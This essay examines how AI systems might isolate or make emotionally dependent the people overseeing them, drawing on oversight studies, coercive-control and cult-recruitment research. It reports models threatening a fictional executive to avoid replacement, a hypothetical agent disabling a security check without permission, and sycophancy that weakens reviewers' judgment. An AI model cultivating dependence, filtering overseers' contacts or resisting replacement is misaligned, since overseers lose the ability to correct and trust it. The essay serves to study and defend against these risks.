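# How AI systems could isolate and make dependent the humans meant to oversee them

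## What overseers do and how a relationship with an AI system could impair it

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that natural persons oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The paper adds that oversight does not arise by accident; somebody has to assign the role and train the person who fills it. An overseer, then, is a person whose job includes testing, approving, monitoring, correcting or stopping an AI system. A customer who happens to spot an error is not an overseer, though the same person can be both user and overseer, like a radiologist who works with a diagnostic tool and also overrides it.

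Most research on why oversight fails concerns attention and skill. Overseers tire, trust fluent output and fall out of practice. A less familiar worry is that someone who spends long hours with a conversational system might see less of colleagues, come to value the system's company, and judge it more gently than the job allows. Much of the relevant evidence comes from people in other situations, such as ordinary chatbot users, cult members or the partners of controlling people, and how far it applies to overseers depends on what they do all day.

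### Four kinds of overseer

Some overseers spend much more time with the system they oversee than others do. Testers at AI developers have some of the closest contact. They prompt an unreleased model for whole working days, often in long conversations, to find out whether it will do something dangerous or dishonest.

A person who supervises AI agents at work may spend just as long with them. Agents are systems that use tools such as a code editor or an email account to carry out multi-step tasks, and the supervisor is usually also the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how supervisors must finish their own work while granting permissions, checking accuracy, judging whether each step is safe and foreseeing what it might lead to. People who face a stream of permission requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention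 to what they approve. Such lapses can be hard to repair later. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that some of a coding agent's actions, such as running a command or reading a secret, may never show up in the code that a reviewer inspects.

An executive who approves a release may hardly talk to the model, relying instead on test results, colleagues and written summaries, some of which an AI tool may have drafted. A regulator is even further removed, working outside the company and relying largely on what it provides. Neither seems likely to form an emotional tie to the system under review. AI is more likely to influence them through AI-mediated tools, meaning software in which AI selects, summarises or drafts what passes between people.

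These jobs depend on one another. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight in real time, oversight of a system's behaviour in aggregate, and oversight of compliance with rules and contracts. In their framework, a person at one level can pass a risk to another. Passing risks on is a safeguard, but it also means that an executive can act only on what the tester has noticed and chosen to report.

### The abilities at stake

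Gaube and colleagues model oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, then monitors again because the intervention has changed the situation. They treat communication with other people mainly as part of intervening. This section treats it separately because loss of contact would affect it first. The four abilities considered here are therefore noticing a problem, judging it, consulting others and acting.

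To notice a problem, overseers must receive the right information and pay attention to it. To judge the system, they need some independence from it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) discusses the difference between overseers who form their own view and those whose view already comes partly from the system's own account; relying on that account erodes their capacity to assess the system. To consult others, overseers need someone to ask and must be willing to ask. To act, they need authority, skill and willingness, the last of which Gaube and colleagues list as a separate condition.

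In a hypothetical case, a reviewer at a software company works alone with the same AI agent for six months and approves its work. The agent writes changes to the company's payment system, explains them in friendly conversation and keeps a memory of earlier exchanges. No one but the reviewer reads the changes. One day the log shows that the agent switched off a security check without permission.

Suppose the trouble is isolation: the loss of contact with people who could offer a second opinion, whether someone imposes it or it comes about gradually. The reviewer may spot the log entry as quickly as ever. But there is no colleague at hand to ask, and after six months without comparison the reviewer may no longer have much sense of what other engineers would find alarming. Consulting goes first and judging follows. (Research on coercive control, the sustained domination of one person by another,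 also suggests that isolation strengthens whatever influence remains.)

Emotional dependency impairs a different part of oversight, which is acting on a problem after noticing and judging it correctly. It means needing a relationship so much that the prospect of losing it affects one's decisions. A dependent reviewer can see the entry, understand exactly what it means, and still put off the report because it might lead the company to retire the agent or wipe its memory. Over time, the reviewer might also begin to make excuses for the agent, or avoid the colleague who would not accept them, which would impair judging and consulting too.

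Curated companionship is a social world in which an AI system supplies, selects or filters the company and opinions a person encounters. A reviewer in this situation might ask for a second opinion but get it from another AI agent, or read an assistant's summary of a team discussion that leaves out the one message raising a concern. This makes the reviewer worse at noticing problems and consulting other people, yet the reviewer may believe that all is well.

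Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, describes a similar danger in intelligence work. An agent that prepares an analyst's morning brief has already selected, ranked and framed the reports before the analyst starts to think. The CIA's deputy director said in April 2026 that AI "co-workers" in the agency's analytic platforms would help draft key judgments within a couple of years. Still, Graves offers a scenario, not a recorded case, and the agent in it filters information, which does not go as far as filtering a person's contacts.

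### Dependency is not automation bias

An overseer may approve an agent's work too quickly because of automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. This can happen with or without an emotional tie to the AI, because people also have ordinary reasons to check less. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some accounts suggested that checking could slacken without the person noticing at the time.

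One way to tell automation bias from emotional dependency is to imagine that the company offers the reviewer a different agent, equally capable and equally familiar with the code. A dependent reviewer would mind the change a great deal, while one with automation bias would have no reason to mind and would probably trust the new agent just as readily. The same test separates emotional dependency from practical need. In a hospital study by Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, a dosimetrist (a specialist who plans radiation treatment) said she would struggle to keep up with her caseload without the AI planning tool. Any equally good tool would presumably have met that need.

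These two problems need different remedies. A forced pause or a clearer screen may help an overseer who isn't checking the system's work, but it does little for one who has noticed a problem and would rather not report it. The two problems can also occur together, and they look the same in the company's records because the overseer signs off in both cases.

### Where the influence could come from

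Two tendencies in AI output could contribute to dependence. Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that general-purpose systems often show it. Relationship-seeking behaviour is output that encourages a user to treat the system as a social partner. Gausen gives emotional mirroring as an example in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute. Both terms describe output, whether or not any person or AI system wants the effect.

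An AI system may well learn to agree with people and sound fond of them without anyone intending it. The developer may only have wanted satisfied customers, and the model doesn't need a plan. Developers often train models on human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers and training makes the better-rated kind more frequent. If people tend to give slightly higher marks to answers that agree with them or sound fond of them, each round of training shifts the model a little further toward such answers. Training for engagement, such as longer or more frequent conversations, would work the same way.

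There is evidence for the main steps in this process. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred sycophantic models to less sycophantic ones and trusted them more. They also cite an analysis of real conversations with the chatbot Claude, in which users gave favourable ratings to exchanges that left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality. Gausen argues that optimising for short-term preferences during training may select features that please people at first and harm them later. Developers might not notice the problem. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing a user's mistaken beliefs, but scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks.

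It is less clear how strongly this pressure affects coding agents. Training that rewards code for passing tests does not reward charm. But companies can also train on supervisors' interactions with agents, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. A reviewer who approves work out of fondness for the agent would add to the training data for the next version.

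A third party, such as a rival company or a foreign intelligence service, might also deliberately use a persuasive chatbot to influence a particular tester. It would not need the best model available, because the researchers Gausen describes used extra training to make small, openly available models as persuasive as leading ones. According to HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security*, the research organisation RAND thinks delusions linked to AI use are unlikely to affect key security roles in the near term. RAND worries more about targeted manipulation of high-risk individuals, or about future systems. Its near-term assessment is only partly reassuring about dependency, which is a much less extreme condition than delusion.

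Finally, a system might cultivate a relationship with its overseer to pursue an aim of its own, such as staying in operation. In simulations that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran in 2025, models from several companies threatened a fictional executive in up to 96 per cent of runs to avoid being replaced. The latest reported rate, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, is near zero. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports this figure but notes that Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios much like the test, and that in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models did.

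The simulations show that a model could threaten the person about to replace it, in a setting where the researchers had deliberately closed off gentler options. Anthropic knew of no such threats in real deployments when it published the results. The researchers also did not test whether a model would try to win someone's affection for the same purpose. Of the possible origins, a by-product of training has the most evidence and the system's own aim has the least. The origin makes little difference to a reviewer who cannot bear to lose the agent, but it matters a lot for detecting the problem, because a by-product of training should show up across many users, while a targeted campaign may affect only one person.

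### Direct evidence from working overseers

Little research on oversight has observed people doing the job. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most of the field is conceptual argument or controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. Studies that do observe real work have tended to be short. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), for example, draws on study sessions with 20 experienced developers who worked on their own coding tasks. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) called for longer-term studies of people who regularly oversee AI.

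At least two studies have now done something like that. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months. Besides teaching, each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week between an AI learning assistant and the 159 students on a statistics course, and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and handed out four questionnaires. The tutors found the work repetitive and felt cut off from students and from one another. When the researchers added a feature for sharing odd or interesting conversations, one tutor spoke of "a sense of community", and it turned out that tutors had already been swapping examples privately. The researchers had also considered the risk that overseers might want a relationship with the AI, but no such wish came up in the workshops.

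That is the closest thing to a direct negative finding, but it is weak. The tutors read logs of other people's conversations with the assistant rather than spending the term talking with it themselves, so they had little chance to grow attached to it. Their regular meetings and teaching also gave them plenty of human contact. And few people would volunteer at a workshop with colleagues that they had become fond of a chatbot.

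Ehsan and colleagues followed 42 radiation-oncology staff at a five-site hospital system for a year, through 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked with the AI planner. They studied reliance and skill, and found quicker approvals and growing self-doubt. They did not set out to study attachment, but the way staff talked about the tool is suggestive. Early on, some called it a "teammate" or an "assistant". Later they spoke of becoming "AI babysitters" and "button-pushers". Staff seem to have grown more resentful than fond of the tool as they got used to it, but it produced dose plans and offered little conversation.

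Nobody appears to have published a study of people in the invented reviewer's position, who talk every day with the system they must judge. Such a study would have to record, over months, how often they turn to colleagues, how they would react to losing the system, and whether they still report the faults they find. Even for the general public, Bengio and colleagues found little research that follows sustained chatbot use over time. They also call it highly speculative that eroded decision-making skills could weaken human oversight of AI.

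## Theory: what research on coercive control and cult recruitment explains

There are no studies of people in the overseer's position, so the closest theory comes from research on prisoners of war, abused partners and converts to new religions. Some of these people could not leave, while others were free to leave at any time, and most of them did. Overseers clearly belong to the freer group, so the research on religious recruitment is often the better guide, but the idea that isolation gives one party power over another draws heavily on research on prison camps.

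### Isolation and control

During the Korean War, interrogators pressed captured American airmen to confess to crimes they had not committed, and some did. Americans feared that the men had undergone "brainwashing", a word the journalist Edward Hunter had introduced into English in 1950 as a translation of a Chinese phrase, according to *Brainwashing the cybernetic spectator*. The US Air Force wanted a more exact account, so it interviewed the returned airmen at length. Biderman analysed the interviews in the 1957 paper *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War*. About half of the 235 returned airmen had some direct experience of attempts to extort a false confession. Biderman found few methods in their stories that police and inquisitors had not used for centuries.

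He sorted the interrogators' methods into eight groups: isolation, control over what the prisoner could perceive, exhaustion, threats, occasional indulgences, displays of total power, degradation, and enforcement of trivial rules. He listed isolation first and wrote that it removes the social support that helps a prisoner resist, turns the prisoner's attention inward, and makes him dependent on the interrogator.

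Isolation makes a prisoner dependent on his interrogator for advice. A prisoner who wonders whether a half-admission would be so bad might normally ask a fellow officer, who might laugh or be horrified. In solitary confinement he can ask only the interrogator, who has an interest in the answer. Biderman also lists a milder variant, group isolation, in which prisoners presumably keep one another's company but lose everyone else's. A small team testing a secret AI model is in a somewhat similar position, but its isolation is less complete because its members go home at night.

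The indulgences, such as a small favour or a friendlier tone, give the prisoner a reason to comply and stop him from getting used to deprivation. An occasional cigarette, for example, keeps him hoping for another when he might otherwise learn to do without.

Biderman deliberately left physical torture out of his chart. Many prisoners had suffered violence, but he judged pain neither necessary nor particularly effective, and attempts to get confessions that involved violence were especially likely to fail. Forced standing worked better because the pain seemed to come from the prisoner's own body, so he ended up struggling against himself.

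Even these methods had limited success. None of the few men who got the full treatment became the sincerely repentant criminal the interrogators wanted. Nearly everyone under serious pressure both complied and resisted, but they usually resisted more than they complied. The interviews also cannot show what isolation does by itself, because prisoners usually faced several methods together.

Biderman headed the middle column of his chart "Effects" and added "Purposes" with a question mark, because he had inferred the purposes from the effects and thought the interrogators probably saw their methods differently. This matters for AI because it means isolation can have its effects whatever the person imposing it intends, and it might have them even when nobody imposes it.

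Coercive control is a sustained pattern of isolating, monitoring and regulating another person that takes away their independence. According to *Women Are Safe Only When They Are Free and Equal*, people had applied the term to hostages and prisoners of war before the sociologist Evan Stark developed it into an account of domestic abuse. In *Re-Presenting Woman Battering* (1995), Stark criticized the habit of treating abuse as a series of separate assaults, and likened the fear, isolation and entrapment of some battered women to those of hostages.

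Stark and Hester (2019), in *Coercive Control*, distinguish coercion, which uses force or threats to get a particular response, from control, which works indirectly, for example by withholding money or monitoring someone's time. They estimate that in perhaps a third of cases the victim ends up trapped without any notable violence. They also describe research on 965 separated couples whom an Arizona court had ordered into mediation. Some of the women reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats to their lives after the separation. Of these women, 80 per cent had lived with moderate to high control during the marriage but little or no physical violence, so control had been a better warning sign than earlier violence.

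Police had trouble seeing this because they dealt with one incident at a time. In Northumberland, a man was no more likely to face criminal sanctions after his fiftieth offence than after his first. Someone who audits an AI system one conversation at a time could miss a pattern in the same way. A single message that praises the reviewer's judgment or offers to save them a meeting with a colleague is harmless, but two hundred such messages over six months may leave the reviewer isolated and dependent on the system.

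The concept fits AI less well in other respects. Stark thought that men's coercive control of female partners drew its strength from sexual inequality, and he distinguished it from control in institutions or other relationships. A controlling husband can rely on what relatives and neighbours expect of a wife, but a chatbot has no such social support. The overseer's case may be closer to "constraint through commitment", a pattern researchers found in interviews with divorcing mothers, in which one or both partners limited the other, or themselves, to keep the marriage going. A reviewer who stops mentioning the agent's mistakes at lunch to avoid an argument is limiting themselves in a similar way, without anyone telling them to.

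### Why intermittent kindness binds

Isolation explains why people lose their outside checks, but not why they would feel affection for the person who isolates them. The psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter proposed to explain this affection as traumatic bonding, a strong attachment that people form to someone who has power over them and alternates kindness with mistreatment.

The theory has two parts. The first is an imbalance of power, which leaves the weaker person relying on the stronger one for safety and, increasingly, for a sense of their own worth. The second is the alternation between abuse and affection. After an episode of abuse, the abuser apologises or turns affectionate, so the relief comes from the same person who caused the distress. Because the victim cannot predict when this will happen, they keep hoping for it through long bad spells. One explanation comes from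 research on learning. Animals and people keep trying for longer after rewards end if the rewards were irregular than if they came every time, because they can't easily tell the end of the rewards from another gap.

Dutton and Painter (1993), in *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*, tested the theory on 75 women who had recently left abusive partners, 50 of whom had suffered physical violence. They used interviews and questionnaires to measure each woman's attachment to her former partner, her trauma symptoms and her self-esteem, and repeated the measurements six months later. They also asked how much abuse there had been, how intermittent it was and how power had shifted between the partners.

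The women's attachment had fallen by only about 27 per cent after six months. *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* found that total abuse, intermittency and differences in power together accounted for 55 per cent of the variance between women in how attached they still felt at that point. Intermittency and changes in the balance of power were among the strongest predictors.

These are good results for a theory of this kind, but they are correlations. A woman who still loved her former partner might remember more of his kindness, and so report more alternation. Since all 75 women had left abusive relationships, we also can't tell from the figures whether feelings for an ordinary former partner would have faded faster.

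This kind of attachment does not seem to require captivity. For *The Invisible Abuser*, Lesiak and Gelsthorpe (2025) interviewed 18 women in Britain who had been financially independent of their abusive partners and had often lived apart from them. All had stayed for love alone. Many compared the attachment to an addiction, and three had moved to another city to avoid contact. The study recruited only women who fitted this description, so it shows that such bonds exist but can't show how often they form. Captivity doesn't reliably produce them either. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe cite an FBI database of more than 1,200 hostage and barricade incidents, in which only about 8 per cent of victims showed any feature of Stockholm syndrome, the popular name for a hostage's attachment to a captor.

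They also argue that abusers create the attachment deliberately. That may often be true, but they interviewed only the women and inferred the men's intentions. The women's dependence would have been just as real if some of the men had simply been volatile.

Traumatic bonding is hard to apply to AI because it depends on intermittent mistreatment, and most chatbots are agreeable nearly all the time. On the learning account, a habit built on steady reward should fade fairly quickly once the reward stops, so traumatic bonding predicts less lasting attachment to a chatbot than to a partner who is both cruel and charming. A coding agent does give intermittent reward, because it solves one problem brilliantly and botches the next. This could keep a reviewer trying again, as a slot machine keeps a gambler playing. But persistence at a task isn't fondness, and an agent's bug doesn't frighten anyone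 the way a partner's rage does. If overseers do become emotionally dependent on AI systems, ordinary attachment to pleasant company is a more likely cause than traumatic bonding.

### How people join a new religion

Research on cult recruitment starts with the pleasant company that recruits find in a group. *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965) studied a small millenarian group on the American West Coast that later became well known as the Unification Church, or the "Moonies". John Lofland and Rodney Stark (not Evan Stark) observed the group for well over a year and also interviewed families, workmates and people who had taken an interest but never joined.

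Their model has seven conditions, each of which narrows the pool of potential recruits. The recruit must have felt lasting tension, tend to see problems in religious terms, and already think of themselves as a religious seeker. They must meet the group at a turning point, such as a failed degree or a move to a new town. They must then form an emotional bond with a member, have outside attachments that are weak or fail to hold them back, and finally spend a lot of time with committed believers.

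In this account, converts befriend members before they accept the group's beliefs. "Lester", a graduate student and the most intellectual of the early converts, turned his life over to the group's missionary some weeks before he could reconcile its doctrine with his reason. She kept answering his questions while he resolved the problems he had found in the doctrine. Lofland and Stark sum up conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Even in prison, much of the persuasion came through personal bonds. They cite Edgar Schein's research on prisoners of the Chinese, in which the most powerful influence on a prisoner was often a cellmate who had already reformed.

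The group seldom had to break its recruits' outside ties, because most converts had nobody nearby who was close enough to notice or to feel entitled to object. Where a close tie did exist, the outcome was uncertain. One newly married student was drifting towards the group, and his wife grew embarrassed by his involvement. He eventually told the group in tears that he was finished with them, although he still thought their message was probably true. His wife's influence had led him to leave months before his belief faded. A colleague might similarly change how an overseer acts towards an AI system without first changing the overseer's mind about it.

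Outside contact can also come too late, when a convert's beliefs already explain why other people would disagree. One soldier wrote home about his new faith, and his mother called him a fanatic. He was hurt, then took her rejection as a sign that he was sharing in God's suffering.

The last condition was intensive interaction, meaning daily and even hourly access to committed members. It separated people who only professed belief from those who gave the group their time and money. Several early recruits professed the doctrine for many months but became fully committed only after the missionary moved in with two of them.

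This is one small group, with 21 converts by the middle of 1963, and the researchers had full information on 15 of them. Lofland at first suggested that the model applied universally. According to a reference entry by Breschel, he later maintained that he had offered it only as an example of how to model a particular movement.

Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested the model on an American Buddhist movement whose members did not live communally. Snow took part in the movement for a year and a half, and he and Phillips analysed 504 testimonies from its newspaper. The testimonies did not establish that tension comes before conversion. Members recalled about three personal problems each from before they joined, but surveys of ordinary Americans also found many problems, and converts tend to reinterpret their past to fit their new beliefs. Snow and Phillips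 found little support for the model as a whole, but they did find support for two of its conditions, an emotional bond and intensive interaction. They thought conversion was highly unlikely in any setting without these.

That result makes it harder to keep susceptible people out of oversight jobs. The personal troubles that an employer might screen for are the weak part of the model. One of the strong parts, long hours of contact, is part of the job for testers and people who supervise agents. Snow and Phillips do not include weakened outside ties in their two essentials, so isolation may make an attachment more likely without being necessary for it.

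### Closed environments and frightened followers

Lofland and Stark explain how people join. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton was more interested in what a closed environment does to people once they are inside. His *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) grew out of interviews in Hong Kong with 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through political re-education in China. He described eight features by which to judge any such environment:

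- **Milieu control:** the group controls communication, including, as far as it can, what members say to themselves.
- **Mystical manipulation:** leaders stage experiences that seem spontaneous.
- **The demand for purity:** members must strive for a perfection they cannot reach.
- **The cult of confession:** members must reveal their faults, which then belong to the group.
- **Sacred science:** the doctrine is beyond question and claims the authority of science.
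- **Loading the language:** stock phrases bring awkward lines of thought to an end.
- **Doctrine over person:** when experience and doctrine conflict, the member must distrust the experience.
- **The dispensing of existence:** the group decides who counts as fully human or worthy of salvation.

Of Lifton's eight criteria for thought reform, only milieu control has an obvious counterpart in the overseer's world, where an AI system could curate the company the overseer keeps. The other seven mostly need a doctrine and people to enforce it. Still, any reviewer might recognise the temptation behind "doctrine over person", which is to distrust their own unease because the system's explanation sounds so complete.

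Alexandra Stein, a social psychologist and former member of a political cult, tries to explain the emotional side in *Terror, Love and Brainwashing* (2017). She builds on attachment theory, which John Bowlby began and which describes how children seek out a protective adult when they are afraid. Some children have a caregiver who is also the source of the fear. They want to run both towards the adult and away, and neither relieves the fear. Psychologists call the resulting confusion disorganised attachment.

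Stein argues that cults put adults in the same position. The group first becomes a follower's only source of comfort by crowding out friends and family. It also frightens the follower with exhaustion, punishment or talk of catastrophe. The follower then has only the group to turn to for comfort, and becomes less and less able to think clearly about the relationship. This account combines Biderman's isolation and Dutton and Painter's alternation in a single mechanism. It also implies a remedy, which is a trusted person outside the group to whom the follower can turn. However, the evidence is mainly case histories and interviews with former members, who may understand their time in the group differently from those who stayed.

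How well the theory applies to AI depends on where the overseer's fear comes from. An overseer who is afraid of missing a deadline or losing the job may find the AI system more soothing than anything else at work. This could lead to emotional dependency, but it lacks the trap that Stein describes because the source of comfort isn't also the source of fear. The theory would apply more fully to a system that an overseer both feared and relied on. In Anthropic's experiments, the simulated blackmail threatened a fictional executive, but the executive had no reason to find the model comforting.

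### How many people the Moonies kept

By the mid-1970s, anxious parents were hearing that cults used nearly irresistible and irreversible techniques on their adult children. Some paid "deprogrammers" tens of thousands of dollars or pounds to kidnap their children and hold them until they renounced the group. Researchers could test the claim about these techniques by counting how many people resisted recruitment and how many recruits later left.

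The sociologist Eileen Barker studied more than a thousand people who agreed to attend a residential Unification Church workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years (Barker 2011, *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*). When her book on the subject came out, The Spectator (1984) reported that 10 per cent had joined for more than a week and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later. An American psychologist's study of 104 potential recruits at around the same time had very similar results.

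At the workshops, members never left guests alone and showered them with compliments. Someone in Liverpool told Barker that she had a beautiful nose. Most guests still did not join, and most who joined later left, so the treatment was neither irresistible nor irreversible. Since people responded differently to the same workshop, a good part of the explanation must lie in the people themselves. Barker thought that complete external control and completely free choice were both unlikely, and set out to discover how the person and the surroundings together led to conversion.

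She also saw what the stronger theory did to families. Converts whom deprogrammers had seized often went back to the movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents, though left alone they would probably have drifted away. (Claims of undue influence can also serve to discredit people who merely disagree, a danger that any safeguard for overseers has to take into account.)

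Some defenders of the brainwashing idea replied that 4 per cent was astonishingly high. They pointed out that only about 1 per cent of the crowd at one of the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward, and those people then went home to their families and jobs, whereas the Moonies had turned weekend guests into full-time members. The comparison is a little unfair, since someone who signs up for a residential workshop has already shown more interest than someone in a stadium. But it shows that a small percentage can be a large effect when the commitment is so great.

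Another reply is that London may have been a milder case than the San Francisco area, where recruiters often concealed who they were and workshop leaders steered conversation away from anything off the theme. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, who defended the concept of brainwashing in 1997, treated it as a process that makes leaving very hard for some established members. On that view, the guests who never joined are irrelevant. The departures Barker recorded within two years are still evidence against a powerful hold on the average recruit, but we can learn little from them about the forty in a thousand who remained.

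Barker's figures refute the claim that a group can convert almost anyone. They are consistent with a moderate effect on a minority, and many of Barker's opponents would have been satisfied with that weaker claim. Biderman, who had found that none of the prisoners he studied fully converted, could have accepted it too.

An effect that occurs in only a minority of people can matter more for oversight than for religion. Nobody knows what share of reviewers would become so attached to an AI system that they kept quiet about its faults, and religious workshops are no basis for estimating it. If the share were 4 per cent and each case arose independently, a company with 20 reviewers would have a 56 per cent chance of employing at least one such person. One is enough to let a serious fault through if each reviewer has sole charge of some part of the product. The risk is far smaller if two people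 check everything.

### A shared delusion with no leader

In all these accounts, someone wants a confession, obedience or a convert. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that needs no such person. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. The paper suggests that a user and a chatbot can do something similar, though it refers to a chatbot's "beliefs" only as shorthand for the role the chatbot plays.

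The loop begins when a user brings a suspicion or a hope to a chatbot. Training has made the chatbot inclined to agree, so it supports the idea fluently and with apparent confidence. The user takes this as independent confirmation and returns with a firmer version. Because that version is now part of the conversation, the chatbot's next answer adapts to it. Unlike a cult recruit, who adopts beliefs the group already holds, the user supplies the belief that the chatbot strengthens.

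Whether such a loop grows without limit depends on how much each side passes on. Suppose that each unit of added conviction in the user draws *a* units of added support from the chatbot, and each unit of that support adds *b* units to the user's conviction. The first unit of conviction then grows to 1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *ab*) as long as *ab* is below one. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the initial conviction grows by a third. If both are 0.9, it grows about fivefold, and if *ab* reaches one, it grows without limit. A sceptical colleague weakens the loop by lowering *b*, and a small reduction has the most effect when the loop is strong.

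Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in 300 simulated ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played users with different degrees of paranoia. Another copy played the chatbot, with one of six assigned manners that ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other, as the theory requires. But the study doesn't show that this influence is strong enough to make paranoia keep escalating, and no humans took part. Real users also get bored, sleep and talk to friends, which could interrupt the process, and newer chatbots may adapt less readily.

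An overseer could come to overrate an agent through ordinary work exchanges. Suppose a reviewer thinks the agent is careful and says so while asking it to explain a change. The agent's explanation then emphasizes how careful the change was. After six months of such exchanges, stored in the agent's memory, the reviewer could have a high opinion of the agent based largely on their own early praise. The reviewer wouldn't need to feel affection for the agent or believe it has feelings. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study of general-knowledge questions in which people's beliefs shifted more when they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious mattered less. Professional overseers, who know better than most how capable the systems are, may therefore have no special protection.

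Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, extend this idea from single beliefs to the ways people test beliefs. They imagine society splitting into "dyadic bubbles" of one user and one AI system, each with its own criteria for truth. Adding more AI agents to a bubble would still leave only one human in it. This is conjecture, which they illustrate with clinical reports of delusions. Some users also break out of the pair by promoting their AI persona to other people online. The new feature of curated companionship would be that the user has no other person in the bubble to disagree with, unlike the convert in Lofland and Stark's group.

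### Which parts carry over to AI

The theories share many ingredients, but a chatbot can have some without having the rest, so the table lists them separately. The second column rates an ordinary commercial chatbot on each ingredient, and the last covers what the job of overseeing might change.

| Component | With a chatbot | Reason | What an overseer's job may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement | Absent | The user can close the window | The overseer can't easily drop the system during an assignment |
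| Physical threat | Absent | A chatbot cannot hurt a user who resists it | Very little |
| Isolation from other people | Partly present | A chatbot cannot forbid contact, but time with it may replace company | Secrecy rules or solitary work may remove colleagues |
| Control over what the person sees | Partly present | Users have other sources of information | AI-mediated tools may filter reports and messages |
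| Power over the person | Partly present | Users may defer to a chatbot's knowledge, but Dohnány and colleagues note that they can give it new instructions or start afresh | The overseer has formal authority over the system |
| Kindness alternating with mistreatment | Absent | Most chatbots are steadily agreeable | An agent's successes and failures alternate, but without cruelty |
| Emotional bond | Partly present | Some users form one and many do not | Testers and agent supervisors have more opportunity than executives |
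| Constant availability | Present | It answers at any hour | Long contact is part of the work |
| Personal knowledge | Present | Users confide in it, and many systems keep a memory | Months of shared work add detail |
| Agreement and praise | Present | Training tends to favour them | The agent may praise the very judgment it depends on |
| Closed doctrine and fellow believers | Partly present | There is no fixed doctrine, but a pair can build its own | Several agents may seem to agree independently |
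| A leader's intent | Usually absent | Agreeableness can be a by-product of training | A hostile third party could supply the intent |

The components fully present in ordinary chatbot use are all things that attentive company provides. A good salesman provides them too, as did the Moonies' weekend workshops. Chatbot use lacks the confinement, violence and cruelty that make coercive control coercive, so it would be misleading to call it coercive control. The term also implies a culprit. British guidance defines controlling behaviour as making a person subordinate or dependent, partly by isolating them from support. A chatbot might contribute to the same result, but usually nobody would intend it.

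The last column makes this picture less reassuring, because an employer can supply what the AI system lacks. A tester who works alone on an unreleased model and may not discuss it at home is isolated by the terms of the job, although the employer meant only to protect a secret and save a salary. In Biderman's chart, isolation has its effects whatever its purpose. A pleasant, knowledgeable and always available AI system is then the obvious thing for the tester to talk to.

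### What would refute the comparison

A study of overseers could test each part of the comparison. If isolation matters, reviewers who work alone should become less accurate or slower to report faults than reviewers who spend equal hours with the same system but have colleagues reading the same output. If the two groups do equally well after many months, we can learn little about oversight from prison camps and abusive marriages.

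If reviewers who say they would miss the agent badly still report as many of its faults as those who wouldn't, their attachment doesn't affect their work. The theory of traumatic bonding predicts that people form stronger and longer-lasting attachments to a system that is sometimes cold or hostile than to one that is reliably pleasant. If the reliably pleasant system proves harder to give up, the theory is the wrong one to apply here.

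To test for the feedback loop, a company could ask an outsider to judge the agent from the same logs the long-serving reviewer read. If the reviewer's opinion is no more favorable than the outsider's, months of mutual agreement have not inflated it. A more favorable opinion would be harder to interpret, because the reviewer also knows more about the agent and may have good reasons to trust it.

A study that found no cases would be weak evidence unless it were fairly large. If the true rate were 4 per cent, researchers would need to follow about 74 overseers before finding no cases became surprising at the usual 5 per cent level. The study by Faas and colleagues had only eight university tutors. Even if they had spent their term talking with the assistant, finding no attachment among them would be compatible with a rate of up to about 31 per cent.

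Researchers would also need to start collecting data before overseers become attached to the AI system. Lonely people may seek out the system's company, in which case isolation and attachment would be correlated even if neither the system nor the job had isolated anyone. Asking overseers afterwards how sociable they used to be would not rule this out, because they may reinterpret their past to fit the present, as Snow and Phillips suspected their converts did. Recording whom each overseer talks to in the month before the assignment begins would be much less vulnerable to this bias.

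## Case reports: overseers who took the side of those they supervised

Nobody has followed AI overseers long enough to test these predictions. But people in comparable jobs have sometimes grown too close to those they supervised, and a few caused enough damage to prompt a public inquiry. An FBI agent in Los Angeles spent most of 18 years vouching for a source who was also his lover. Two employees of a New York prison did favours for two murderers, who then escaped. These people, like AI overseers and unlike prisoners of war, held formal authority over the other party and went home at night. In a third case, which involved AI directly, a tester at Google concluded that a chatbot was a person.

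### The FBI agent and his source

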